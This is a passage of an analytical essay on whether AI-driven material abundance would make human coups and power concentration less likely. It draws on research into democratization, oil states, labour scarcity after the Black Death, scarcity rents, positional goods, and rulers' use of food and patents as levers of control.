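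Promises might become easier to believe, however. Drexler suggests that strong AI could allow agreements that nobody can carry out today. He also says that one party's wealth need not threaten another's security, but leaves the detailed case for later. Fearon points out that a rising state can reassure its rivals by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did by letting others gain territory in compensation. An equivalent for AI would be to share control of the machines as well as their output, which is much more than most promises of abundance offer.

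### Enough for whom?

Participants in an online discussion of extreme power concentration disagreed about whether people who have nearly everything would still attempt coups. One argued that a coup becomes less appealing as people come close to satisfying their selfish wants. He gave the example of Norway, a rich democracy that found oil and did not become noticeably more authoritarian. He expected Norway to remain a democracy and share the proceeds even if oil made up 95% of its economy.

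Another participant replied that factions might seize power because they feared for their survival, which is Fearon's problem inside a single country. He thought such fears would become more common once rulers no longer had to worry about popular revolt, and that countries like Nigeria and Congo were more typical of what resource wealth does. The first participant answered that he was talking only about countries that were already rich and democratic, but admitted that his evidence was one country, which gets far less than 95% of its income from oil. Neither had much evidence, but the argument about fear seems stronger, because abundance doesn't reassure someone who expects a rival to arrest him.

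Others in the discussion suggested that if the people in control were rich enough, even a slightly altruistic one could support everybody else with a tiny fraction of his wealth. The objection was that others in control might be callous or cruel, and that people under their power could not simply move to the kinder one's territory.

Some people also want power for its own sake. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic" for his argument. Command of an army is a positional good, so growth can't provide it for everyone who wants it.

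Abundance could even make a taste for power matter more. In the earlier example with u = c / (c + 1) and thousandfold growth, a person with 10% of the total scores 0.9901 and a person with 90% scores 0.9989. Losing most of one's goods then matters so little that a small additional motive can decide whether to gamble them on becoming ruler. Suppose a bidder values ruling itself at 0.01 on this scale, where having nothing scores 0 and complete satisfaction scores 1. With 1.5-fold growth, this lowers the chance of success needed to justify a bid only from 67% to 66%. With thousandfold growth, the chance needed falls from 90% to 42%.

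This changes if defeat leaves the plotter with a score of 0, through execution or a miserable life in prison. The same person then needs a 73% chance of success with 1.5-fold growth and a 99% chance with thousandfold growth. Abundance is a strong deterrent in this case because the plotter has a very good life to lose. But it deters him only if courts and armed forces he doesn't control can defeat and punish him, which AI might make harder. Abundance therefore can't replace a balance of power, though it can strengthen one.

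Finally, some people's wants may have no limit. A person can eat only so much, but someone who wants to build as many temples as possible, or fill distant galaxies with people who share their beliefs, can always use more resources. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that very rich people would quickly satisfy their limited wants, so most of their spending would go towards any unlimited ones. Forethought is very uncertain about what people will want in the long run.

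Even a weak unlimited want can reverse the effect of abundance. Suppose the same person, with u = c / (c + 1), has no taste for power but gains an extra thousandth of a point for every unit they have. With 1.5-fold growth, the extra term is too small to notice, and they need a 67% chance of success for seizing power to be worthwhile. With thousandfold growth, their limited want is satisfied and the extra term outweighs everything else, so they need only a 50% chance.

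People with unlimited wants could still cooperate. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy and value their private projects a thousand times as much as a project that everyone likes. If they all fund the shared project, each gets a million times as much of it as they could fund alone, so the deal is a thousand times better for each person than spending on private projects. But one person who seized all million galaxies for private projects would do a thousand times better than under the deal. If that person valued each additional galaxy as much as the first, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of seizing them all would be worth as much as the deal.

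Forethought also suggests that people with limited wants may end up with few resources, because they are less willing to take risks for more and would trade most of what they have to those who always want more. If so, the people best placed to seize power would be those least satisfied by abundance. A small group could still attempt a coup even if nearly everyone else had lost interest in seizing power.

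## Did wealth free people in the past, or did being needed?

In 1800 nearly everybody was poor and hardly anybody could vote. Today most of the richest countries are democracies, which seems to support the hope that abundance weakens rulers. But as people in those countries got richer, their rulers also came to need them much more, as skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

Wealth and being needed could each have freed people. In Emerson's terms, wealth makes people depend less on their rulers, while being needed makes rulers depend more on their people. The two mostly grew together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Labour-replacing AI would separate them by bringing wealth while removing the need for workers. This should make people freer still if wealth is what freed them, but if being needed did, AI could remove the source of their freedom.

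### Rich democracies survive

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) followed 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 to find out why rich countries tend to be democratic. Wealth might turn dictatorships into democracies, or it might only help keep alive democracies that arose for other reasons.

Richer democracies were less likely to collapse. A democracy with an income per head below $1,000 (in 1985 prices) had a 12.5% chance of collapsing in any given year, which implies an expected life of about eight years. Between $1,001 and $2,000, the chance was 5.7%. No democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, at $6,055, although 32 democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level.

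Dictatorships followed a less regular pattern. Their yearly chance of becoming democracies rose from 0.7% in the poorest countries to 6.4% at incomes between $5,001 and $6,000, then fell to 3.3% above $7,000. Spain, East Germany and the Soviet Union all stayed dictatorships for years after passing $5,000. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that wealth greatly helps existing democracies survive but does little to create new ones.

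Their figures allow a rough check. If p is the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy and q is the chance that a democracy collapses, the long-run share of democracies is

p / (p + q)

For countries below $1,000, this gives 0.0066 / (0.0066 + 0.125), or 5%. Above $5,000, it gives 0.0571 / (0.0571 + 0.0023), or 96%. If dictatorships above $5,000 had given way as rarely as those below $1,000, the share would still be 0.0066 / (0.0066 + 0.0023), or 74%. The survival of democracies therefore accounts for most of the difference between rich and poor countries, but Przeworski and Limongi seem too dismissive of the rest. The evidence on rich dictatorships is thin either way, with only eight transitions above $5,000.

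Przeworski and Limongi's explanation for why wealth protects democracy is close to Drexler's argument that people with plenty gain little by seizing more. They add that a rich country takes longer to rebuild what a fight over dictatorship destroys. Their finding is the best historical evidence that abundance can make seizing power less attractive. However, the rulers of these rich democracies also needed their citizens' work and taxes. Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil, where a country can be rich while its rulers depend less on its citizens.

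### The same country as it gets richer

Comparing rich countries with poor ones can't show that wealth causes democracy. The United States is both richer and more democratic than Colombia, but something in the two countries' distant past may explain both differences. In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) asked whether a country such as Colombia becomes more democratic as it gets richer. They gave each country a fixed effect, a constant that accounts for whatever about the country stays the same throughout the period, so that their estimates reflect only changes within countries.

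Their main data cover 150 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000, with democracy scored from 0 to 1. In simplified form, their equation is

democracy now = α × democracy five years ago + γ × log of income five years ago + country effect + year effect

Without the country effects, γ is 0.072 and α is 0.706. A lasting 10% rise in income then raises the democracy score by about 0.007 at first. Because each period's democracy carries over into the next, the eventual rise is 0.007 / (1 − 0.706), or 0.024, which is small beside the gap of 0.5 between the United States and Colombia. With the country effects, γ falls to 0.010 with a standard error of 0.035, which is indistinguishable from zero. Acemoglu and colleagues also found no positive effect when they used past savings rates and trading partners' incomes to isolate changes in income, or when they studied 1900 to 2000.

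This result doesn't rule out the original 0.072, because two standard errors either side of 0.010 gives a range from −0.060 to 0.080. Another estimator that Acemoglu and colleagues tried does rule it out, giving −0.129 with a standard error of 0.076. But over the past 500 years, the countries that grew most also became more democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that countries set off on different paths at turning points such as European colonisation, some towards both prosperity and democracy and others towards neither. They concede that a very slow effect of income could produce the same pattern.

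*Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the original paper's method was bound to make the effect of income on democracy look insignificant, and that a small change to the method reveals a strong effect. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, found significant effects that differed between former colonies and other countries.

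The most useful reply, Treisman's *Economic Development and Democracy* (2020), keeps the country effects but looks at longer periods, using data going back to 1820. It estimates how much a tenfold difference in income raises the chance that a dictatorship will start to hold at least minimally competitive elections. The increase is 1.5 percentage points over one year, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 69 points over 20 years.

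Treisman thinks that wealth makes a country ready for democracy, but that the change usually comes only after something removes the ruler, such as a death, a lost war or an economic crisis. In Indonesia, income per head tripled under Suharto, who still looked secure in 1996. Two years later, during an economic crisis, protesters forced him out and the country became a democracy. Growth probably helped keep him in power until then, as Gellner's bribery fund would suggest, even though the wealth it produced made his regime harder to pass on to a successor.

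More recent work suggests that the effect is stronger in richer countries. *Income and the eventual rise of democracy* (Debowicz et al., 2025) finds that political rights improve after economic expansions in more developed countries but after contractions in less developed ones. *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026) finds that democracy rises with income only above roughly the average level in its sample. *Panel data models with randomly generated groups* (2025) also finds a positive but very small effect.

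Wealth therefore probably helps, but slowly and not everywhere. None of these studies shows that wealth itself frees people, since income usually rises together with schooling, industry and tax revenue. *Income, Democracy, and Growth* (Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde, 2025) finds that the start of sustained growth, rather than high income as such, makes democracy more likely. It suggests that as people acquire skills faster, their interests conflict less with those of the elite, which then has less reason to resist democracy. That explanation depends at least partly on people's skills, not only on their wealth.

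### What rulers needed people for

*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why people who hold power give some of it away. One common explanation is that where growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, the rich had less to fear from voters who might tax them, and less still if they could move their money abroad. Von Knebel also favours explanations based on need. Rulers needed large numbers of willing soldiers, and employers needed educated workers.

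The inequality argument may overstate how much reason a rich elite had to fear democracy. Treisman cites evidence that dictatorships have seized and redistributed land more often than democracies have, and that democracy alone did not produce heavy taxes on the rich.

The evidence on schooling is stronger. In Britain, enrolment among ten-year-olds rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, after industrialists lobbied for public schools because new production methods required skilled workers. Treisman reports an estimate that the spread of primary education accounts for half of the worldwide increase in democracy between 1870 and 2000. But schooling also taught people to read newspapers, organise and negotiate, so we can't tell from this estimate how much of their new power came from being needed. As von Knebel points out, an individual factory owner gained little from mass education, which took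 decades to pay off and benefited his competitors too.

Skills are also hard to seize, like the potatoes that Flemish villagers left in the ground. A ruler can tax a field or a factory much more easily than knowledge in someone's head. Treisman describes how rulers who want revenue from skilled people may have to offer them a say in how to spend it. In this case, rulers need people who are also able to refuse them.

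However, von Knebel's method favours explanations based on need. He set revolutions aside and concentrated on changes that rulers started or helped along, which makes democracy look like the result of a bargain. In an earlier study of past transitions, Treisman found that about two-thirds resulted partly from rulers' mistakes. Many rulers, then, lost power while trying to keep it, rather than calculating that they should share it. Being needed could still have mattered in such cases, because a mistake is more dangerous to a ruler whose people can strike or stop paying taxes.

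Von Knebel concludes that if AI replaces people in factories and armies, voting rights could burden the elite without benefiting them. He thinks rulers might still provide services to keep people content, as Gulf rulers do, and that such governments could be unusually stable because they would have popular support.

### Votes for soldiers

Railways made much larger armies possible, so rulers came to need far more soldiers. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, explain that earlier armies mostly lived off the land they marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could bring it food and ammunition. Among the 13 great powers they studied, the average wartime army grew from about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth.

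Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war mostly took over existing lines or influenced their routes instead of adding track, which makes it less likely that the link arose because governments that wanted large armies built more railways. These armies needed men from every class, but European states other than Prussia mostly let richer men buy their way out of service until late in the nineteenth century.

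Technology later reduced the need for so many men. After acquiring cruise missiles, great powers put about 1.3 percentage points less of their population in uniform during wars. Excluding the two world wars makes this result disappear, so it is much less robust than the one for railways.

Needing more soldiers may have led governments to give more men the vote. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote. Governments widened male suffrage 47 times. The chance of this in a given year was about 1.5% without conscription, whether or not there was a war, 2.3% with conscription in peacetime, and 11.9% with both conscription and war. Over a four-year war, that adds up to a chance of about 40% with conscription and 6% without it.

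Ingesson and colleagues used these data to compare two explanations. Governments might have offered the vote in return for sacrifice, or they might have feared a revolt by armed men. If they feared revolt, they should have made more concessions after wars, when the soldiers came home, and made broader reforms as well as extending the vote. The data support the first explanation and not the second. Conscription also had no detectable effect on reforms that gave the vote only to women, whom states did not conscript in large numbers.

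The bargain gave people less power than it might seem, though. Conscription didn't make democracy in general more likely, and it didn't prevent coups. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, but its army still overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Germany gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, but the emperor, not the elected parliament, chose the chancellor. A conscript also has a weak bargaining position because the state can punish him for refusing to serve. He can still put less effort into fighting, which matters most during a war.

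### Income that needs few workers

Oil comes closer than anything else in history to letting a state grow rich without needing its people. A few thousand workers can produce enough oil to fund a whole state. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives on resource income and so needs little tax from its people. If wealth by itself made people free, oil wealth should free them as well as any other kind.

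Wealth mostly hasn't freed people. Treisman finds that only three kinds of country have ever had an income above about $25,000 per head: developed democracies, dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. Being needed evidently doesn't guarantee freedom either. Singapore has no oil and depends on the work of its people, yet its government has remained moderately authoritarian.

In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross finds that oil producers were about as democratic as other countries until the 1970s. Governments then took control of oil from foreign companies while prices soared. Rulers could now win people over with cheap petrol and government jobs instead of bargaining with them about taxes. Sharing power also became riskier for rulers, because anyone who took over the government would get the oil too. Ross adds that oil exports tend to crowd out industries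 such as textiles, which in other countries brought many women into paid work and then into politics.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected to this research much as Acemoglu and colleagues had objected to research on income, arguing that oil-rich dictatorships might have been dictatorships even without oil. They followed countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian. In many versions of the analysis, it seemed to make them more democratic.

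Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that data spanning so many years mix two different periods. When they separated the periods, they found that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after the changes of the 1970s. Ranjit Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, noticed that many studies dropped observations with missing data. When he estimated the missing values statistically, the results of several conflicting studies became consistent, showing that oil hinders democracy, but only since governments nationalised their oil industries.

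Oil was valuable before the 1970s, but foreign companies kept much of the income. Oil income began to protect dictators when they gained control of it. How much wealth a country has therefore seems to matter less for freedom than who receives it and whose cooperation they need to get it.

### Two emirates and Norway

Norway, Qatar and Kuwait all have monarchs and a great deal of oil or gas. In 2024, output per head was roughly $87,000 in Norway, $76,000 in Qatar and $32,000 in Kuwait, according to the World Bank. Qatari and Kuwaiti citizens live better than these averages suggest, because the averages include large populations of poorly paid migrants. The campaign group Freedom House scores countries' political rights and civil liberties out of 100. In its 2025 report, Norway scored close to the maximum, Kuwait about 30 and Qatar about 25.

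Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family relied heavily on money from merchants, many of them in the pearl trade, according to Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990). Around 1910 the ruler raised taxes to pay for his wars, and several leading pearl merchants left for Bahrain with their boats and crews. He had to drop the new taxes and persuade the merchants to return. When oil money began to arrive in the 1940s, the rulers no longer needed the merchants' taxes. The merchants became richer than ever, but in Crystal's account they gave up much of their say in government in return.

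Kuwait has still had more political participation than Qatar, including an elected assembly from 1963 that could question ministers. But the oil money didn't depend on the assembly's consent, and in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

When Norway struck oil in 1969, it had had a constitution since 1814, governments answerable to parliament since 1884, and votes for all adults since 1913. Nobody could take the oil money without first defeating courts, parties and unions that had existed for generations, so parliament could decide how to tax the oil and how much of the proceeds to save. In the Gulf, oil money helped ruling families who were already in power to stay there.

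Norway, often the hopeful example in arguments about abundance, shows that established institutions can control sudden wealth. But most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and their government still relies heavily on taxing them, so Norway is a poor guide to whether those institutions would last if the state no longer needed anybody's work.

### When workers became scarce

So far, being needed looks like better protection than wealth. If nothing else mattered, people should be freest when workers are scarce. The Black Death is a test of this, because it killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351.

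In England the survivors gained, as Gellner noted, though their rulers tried to prevent it. A law of 1351 fixed wages at pre-plague levels, ordered people to accept work at those wages and punished those who left an employer early. But lords who needed workers quietly offered more, and a villein (an English serf) who ran away could usually find another lord or a town willing to take him. By the middle of the fifteenth century, labourers' wages bought about twice as much as before the plague, and serfdom had largely disappeared.

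Workers were also scarce east of the Elbe, but over the next few centuries lords in Prussia, Poland and Russia tied their peasants to the land. Russian peasants could once leave their lords during the two weeks around St George's Day in late November, but the state suspended this right towards the end of the sixteenth century. In 1649 it abolished the time limit for recovering runaways.

The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that scarce labour should lead to bondage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family farming free land can grow 100 sacks of grain. Nobody will work for a landowner for less than 100, which leaves him nothing to live on. He can profit only if the family can't leave. If the land fills up and an extra family adds only 40 sacks to the harvest, the landowner can hire people for about 40 without force. Domar concluded that any two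 of free land, free peasants and landowners who live off other people's work can exist together, but not all three.

This fits Russia well. Sixteenth-century conquests opened up vast lands to the south and east, and peasants left the older estates to farm them. The state relied on those estates to support its cavalry, so it stopped the peasants from moving. But Domar's argument does not fit England, where serfdom declined after the plague even though there was plenty of spare land. Domar recognised this and thought politics had to explain the difference. The historian Robert Brenner (1976) suggested that peasants in much of western Europe had strong village communities that had long resisted their lords together, while villages further east were newer and weaker.

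*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, models how scarce labour can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer can spend money on coercion, such as guards or influence over the courts, to make refusing a job worse for a worker. Coercion is most profitable when the employer wants a lot of effort from the worker. Scarce labour makes each worker's output more valuable, so the employer wants more effort and has more reason to use force. But it also gives workers better alternatives, which makes their effort more expensive and coercion less worthwhile. Scarcity therefore increases coercion only if it raises the value of workers' output by more than the value of their alternatives.

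For example, suppose that before the plague a worker produces 10 for a lord and could get 4 elsewhere, a gap of 6. Afterwards the worker's output is worth 14. If towns and rival lords compete for workers, the worker might now get 10 elsewhere, so the gap narrows to 4 and coercion falls. If there are few towns and the lords return one another's runaways, the worker might get only 5 elsewhere, despite being needed just as much. The gap then widens to 9, and the lord has more reason to use force than before the plague.

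The same difference exists in the Gulf today. Qatar needs workers at least as much as medieval lords did, and foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of its population. But they can't vote, and their right to stay depends on a sponsoring employer. Until reforms between 2018 and 2020, most needed that employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse or leave. Kuwait's pearl merchants could do both because they had their own boats.

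## What stays scarce when AI makes goods and labour cheap?

Kuwait's pearl merchants could bargain with their ruler because he could not easily replace their money. If machines did nearly all the work, most people would have nothing to offer that was as hard to replace. But some things would still be hard to replace, and their owners might get richer as everything else got cheaper.

Suppose machines cut the monthly food bill of every household in a town from $600 to $100. Each household now has $500 to spare, but the town has no more flats than before. The households bid against one another for the better flats, and part of what they saved on food goes to landlords who had nothing to do with the machines. Economists call this extra income a scarcity rent, which an owner receives because the thing owned cannot readily be reproduced. Owners of mines and patents can also receive scarcity rents.

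Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the United States. Albouy, Ehrlich and Liu (2016), in *Housing Demand, Cost-of-Living Inequality, and the Affordability Crisis*, report that food and clothing fell from 27.4% of consumer spending in 1959 to 10.6% in 2014. Housing and utilities rose only from 16.1% to 18.1%, so most of the share that food and clothing lost went to other things. But since 1970 the price of housing has risen by almost 40% relative to other goods, or by 120% after corrections to the official index. Poorer households spend more of their income on housing, and Albouy and colleagues estimate that its rising relative price has increased real income inequality by 25%.

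### Why prices would survive

Some people in Silicon Valley expect AI to make goods free and money obsolete, an idea that Korinek traces partly to science fiction such as Banks's Culture novels. He replies that economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, even if it is very cheap. For example, a society can't spend the same $100 million on both training an AI system and relieving hunger. A much richer society could afford both but would face the same choice about its next $100 million.

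In a later lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek says people in 1800 would have found it inconceivable that their descendants would be 20 times richer. Yet those descendants still worry about prices, so he prefers the term "material abundance" to "post-scarcity".

He also points out that prices can't all fall relative to one another. If a robot that used to cost as much as a house now costs as much as a chair, a house is worth many more robots than before. Even if everything gets cheaper, a person may not be able to afford a house, because their income may fall faster than its price. Korinek expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, which is an important part of the cost of food.

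This argument shows that people would still face trade-offs amid abundance, but not that anyone would gain power from them. A thousand competing landlords might all charge high rents without any being able to control how a tenant votes.

### A hundred times more goods on the same land

To see how much landowners would gain, suppose people buy only land and one automated good, and at first spend equally on each. Machines then increase the supply of the automated good a hundredfold, while the amount of land stays the same.

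The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people replace one thing with the other. If land becomes 1% more expensive relative to the automated good, people reduce the amount of land they use relative to the good by about σ%. Assuming that σ stays constant, the new pattern of spending is

spending on the automated good / spending on land = 100^((σ − 1) / σ)

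land's share of spending = 1 / (1 + 100^((σ − 1) / σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so people spend a hundredth as much on the automated good as on land. When σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so they spend ten times as much on the good as on land.

| Elasticity of substitution | Land's share of spending | What the rent on all land can buy in automated goods (1 before the change) |
|---|---|---|
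| 0.5 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 9% | 10 |

Landowners can afford more goods in every case, even when land's share of spending collapses (last column). The outcome for other people varies much more. Suppose someone receives 1% of all income from the automated good and owns no land. Before the change, they have 0.5% of total income and can rent 0.5% of the land. With σ at 0.5, they end up with about twice as many goods as before but can rent only a fiftieth as much land. With σ at 2, they can rent nearly twice as much land as before.

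Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show that if production needs a fixed resource that machines cannot easily replace, its owners' share of income eventually approaches 100%. They think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that share is not rising noticeably. They therefore focus on the middle case (σ = 1), in which the share stays constant.

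Housing looks more worrying at first. Albouy and colleagues put its elasticity of substitution near two-thirds, and the formula would then give landowners 91% of spending. But they also find that when people's incomes rise by 10%, people want only about 6.7% more housing. By these estimates, demand for housing is proportional to

(income / price of housing)^(2/3)

On these estimates, if the amount of housing is fixed, its price rises exactly as fast as income, so its share of spending doesn't change. People's reluctance to replace housing with other goods raises the share, and their declining interest in more housing as they get richer lowers it by the same amount. A hundredfold change is far outside the American data behind the estimates, so the exact balance may not hold. Still, landowners seem more likely to keep roughly their present share than to end up with nearly everything.

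### When rents rise

The land example assumes that people have only two things to buy. Song adds a general resource that people can either use to make the automated good or enjoy directly, much as they can use electricity to run a factory or heat a home. The total rent on the fixed good, measured in units of this resource, is

rent = (β / γ) × (M − qX)

M is the total amount of the resource, q is the price of the automated good and X is the quantity people buy, so they spend qX on it. β and γ are the weights people give to the fixed good and to enjoying the resource directly.

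Suppose M is 100 and the two weights are equal. If people spend 40 on the automated good, the rent is 60. If better machines cut that spending to 10, the rent rises to 90. But if people buy so much more at the lower price that they spend 70, the rent falls to 30. Automation therefore raises scarcity rents only if it reduces total spending on the automated good, however far its price falls.

That depends on how quickly people lose interest in having more. Song measures this with the curvature of utility:

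ρ = −x × v″(x) / v′(x)

Here x is the amount of the automated good a person has, and v′(x) is the value of a little more of it. When x rises by 1%, that value falls by about ρ%. If everyone has the same tastes and wealth, automation raises scarcity rents when ρ is above 1, leaves them unchanged when it equals 1 and lowers them when it is below 1. In Song's simulations, productivity rises a hundred-thousandfold. The price of the fixed good then rises from about 2.8 to 9.9 when ρ is 1.8, stays at 3.3 when ρ is 1, and falls from 3.8 to almost nothing when ρ is 0.6.

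Food probably has high curvature, since people can eat only so much. Computing may have low curvature, at least for now, because companies have kept spending more on it while the cost of each calculation has fallen. If people likewise spend more on AI services as they get cheaper, the owners of other scarce things could lose income.

Song also works out who gets to use the fixed good once the automated good has become so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it. A person's share of the fixed good is

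(1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of the fixed good owned

where δ is β / (β + γ), and purchasing power leaves out the rent from the fixed good itself. With δ at one half, someone with 1% of the purchasing power and no land can use 0.5% of the land. Someone with the same purchasing power who owns 5% of the land can use 3% of it. The machines' productivity doesn't appear in the formula, so they could become a thousand times better without changing who gets the land.

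Dividing land equally can even make access less equal. If the people with the most land have the least purchasing power, the two inequalities offset each other, and equal division leaves only the inequality in purchasing power. In Song's simulation of this case, equal division raises the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality towards 1, from 0 to 0.117. When the people with the most land also have the most purchasing power, equal division lowers it from 0.235 to 0.117. The second case seems closer to real life, since people with a lot of land are seldom short of money.

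### Which shortages could ease?

Korinek says in his lecture that land was the economy's bottleneck before labour was, and that the lords who controlled it were the most powerful people. He expects the next bottleneck, whatever it is, to be the most valuable thing in the economy. But its owners may not get to keep that value, just as workers east of the Elbe did not when their labour was scarce.

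Korinek distinguishes things machines can make more of, such as chips, from things they can't. A leading AI chip cost about $60,000 when he wrote in 2024, and he was certain that the same computing power would become much cheaper within a few years. In Song's model, even a fixed stock of chips may not earn a rent forever. If rising productivity lets the same chips do more work and people want only a limited amount of the result, the rent falls from 64 to almost nothing. If the chips cap output while people still want more, the rent rises from about 446 to 607.

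Energy is also likely to become less scarce, because people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight, according to Trammell and Korinek. For now the shortage is mostly of equipment. *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026), a commentary written mainly from an investor's point of view, lists grid connections, gas turbines and transformers among the current bottlenecks. It reports that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and may use about 950 by 2030. People and machines can build more turbines, but whoever has a grid connection in the meantime has an advantage.

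Control of a mineral can bring power even when the mineral earns little income. Rare-earth metals exist in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy people could extract far more of them. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, has such a tiny world market that its owners could never collect much of the world's income. But China refines about 99% of it, according to Candelon and colleagues, and in December 2024 China banned gallium exports to the United States. The ban mattered because American buyers could not quickly find another refiner. New refineries would weaken China's power over buyers, even if gallium stayed expensive.

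The supply of land is harder to increase. Skyscrapers and fast trains make more land useful, and Korinek mentions that machines might eventually settle beyond Earth, but none of these creates another site beside the same harbour. The best sites may become more valuable as more people have the money to bid for them.

Legal permission costs almost nothing to produce, but only a government can issue it. Robots might build a block of flats in a week, but the developer could still wait years for planning consent. A parliament could end such a shortage with one vote or maintain it for centuries. An official who can refuse permission for any reason dominates the applicant in Pettit's sense, however cheap building materials become.

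Attention is limited because a day has only 24 hours. The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that abundant information makes attention scarce. AI assistants could help by sorting through it, but then whoever runs an assistant would influence what its user sees.

### Standing on tiptoe

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that some shortages get worse as a society gets richer. He distinguished the material economy, where output can keep growing, from the positional economy, where one person's gain reduces what others can have. Some positional goods, such as top jobs and old master paintings, are limited in number. Others lose their value when too many people use them, as a cottage in quiet countryside does when the area fills up with more cottages.

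Hirsch compared the result to a crowd at a parade. One person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and everyone's feet hurt. Education can work the same way, because a degree helps someone get a good job when few other people have one. As degrees become common, employers ask for a second one, and families pay more to give their children the same chance of a good job.

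His argument is too broad, since education also teaches people things, and a new railway can give people access to more quiet countryside. But part of it holds however abundant goods become, because even if machines gave every child an excellent education, only one applicant could become head of the central bank.

People may also want something more because others can't have it. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas describes experiments in which people offered about twice as much for a product after learning that some others would have no chance to get it. The experimenters chose the excluded people at random and kept the buyers anonymous, so buyers could not use the product to show off and had no reason to take exclusion as a sign of quality. In another experiment, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made art print but only 21% to that of an AI-generated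 one, apparently because bidders assumed that a machine could always make another.

Imas concludes that people in rich societies will spend more on things whose value depends on a human providing them, such as teaching, nursing, live performance and craft. Some workers would therefore still be needed after machines could do their work, though Imas accepts that labour's share of income might fall. How much freedom these workers had would depend on how many customers they had. A singer with a million fans can ignore any one of them, but a companion to one rich family has to please that family.

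Few positional goods give their owners power over anyone. Nobody needs a particular painting, so its owner can't demand much in return for a look at it. Someone who hands out rank has more power. Louis XIV of France let a favoured courtier hold a candlestick while he got ready for bed, and according to the memoirist Saint-Simon, rich and titled men competed for this honour. The king spent no money on it, and nobody else could grant it. More food or finer furniture would not have made these nobles less dependent on him, although they could have decided to care less about the honour.

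### Shortages that someone keeps going

The shortages described so far come mostly from nature or from how people rank one another, but someone who benefits from a shortage can also create or prolong one. Korinek gives intellectual property as an example. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, but patents and copyrights let the owner exclude them. He notes that a medicine can cost almost nothing to produce and still be too expensive for many patients.

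Sofosbuvir, a pill that cures most cases of hepatitis C, shows how far a drug's price can exceed its production cost. The American company Gilead began selling it in December 2013 at $84,000 for a twelve-week course. Andrew Hill and colleagues estimated in 2014 that mass production would cost $68 to $136 a course. US Senate investigators later found that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans, had spent more than $1 billion on the drug in 2014 to treat fewer than 2.4% of its members with hepatitis C. Many states paid for it only once a patient's liver was badly damaged.

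Gilead licensed Indian companies to make cheap versions of sofosbuvir for poorer countries, so manufacturing capacity was not what limited supply. The patent kept those versions out of the United States. Supporters of patents reply that without them few companies would risk so much money on developing drugs, and sofosbuvir might not exist. This is a serious argument for allowing some artificial scarcity, though it would weaken if AI made research much cheaper. Patients got some relief when the US approved a rival treatment from AbbVie in December 2014, which gave insurers an alternative. Gilead then said that its average discount would rise from 22% to 46%.

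Gilead wanted money from its patients, but governments that control food have sometimes wanted obedience too. In 2016, during severe shortages, Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela began selling subsidised food boxes through local committees linked to the ruling party. It later introduced a "fatherland card" that gave people access to benefits. The New York Times reported that before the May 2018 presidential election Maduro told people with the card to vote, adding, "I give and you give." Party workers near polling stations scanned the cards of people who had voted. In 2019 the UN human rights office described accounts of hungry people whom the committees had left off their lists because they did not support the government.

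Maduro's government probably didn't plan the shortage, which came largely from price controls and a collapse in imports. It is also unclear how much loyalty the boxes won, since the ballot was formally secret and, by the official count, most registered voters stayed at home. But the boxes gave officials a way to punish people, and the threat could work even if they never carried it out.

North Korea's government did more to keep food scarce. For decades most people in its towns depended on state rations, which varied with their job and where they lived. A UN commission concluded in 2014 that the state had used food to control the population and had favoured people it considered crucial to the regime. The ration system broke down during the famine of the 1990s, and people survived by trading in informal markets. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, in *Famine in North Korea* (2007), found that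 the government bought less food abroad as foreign food aid arrived. In 2005, after its best harvest in about a decade, it banned private trade in grain and tried to restore rationing.

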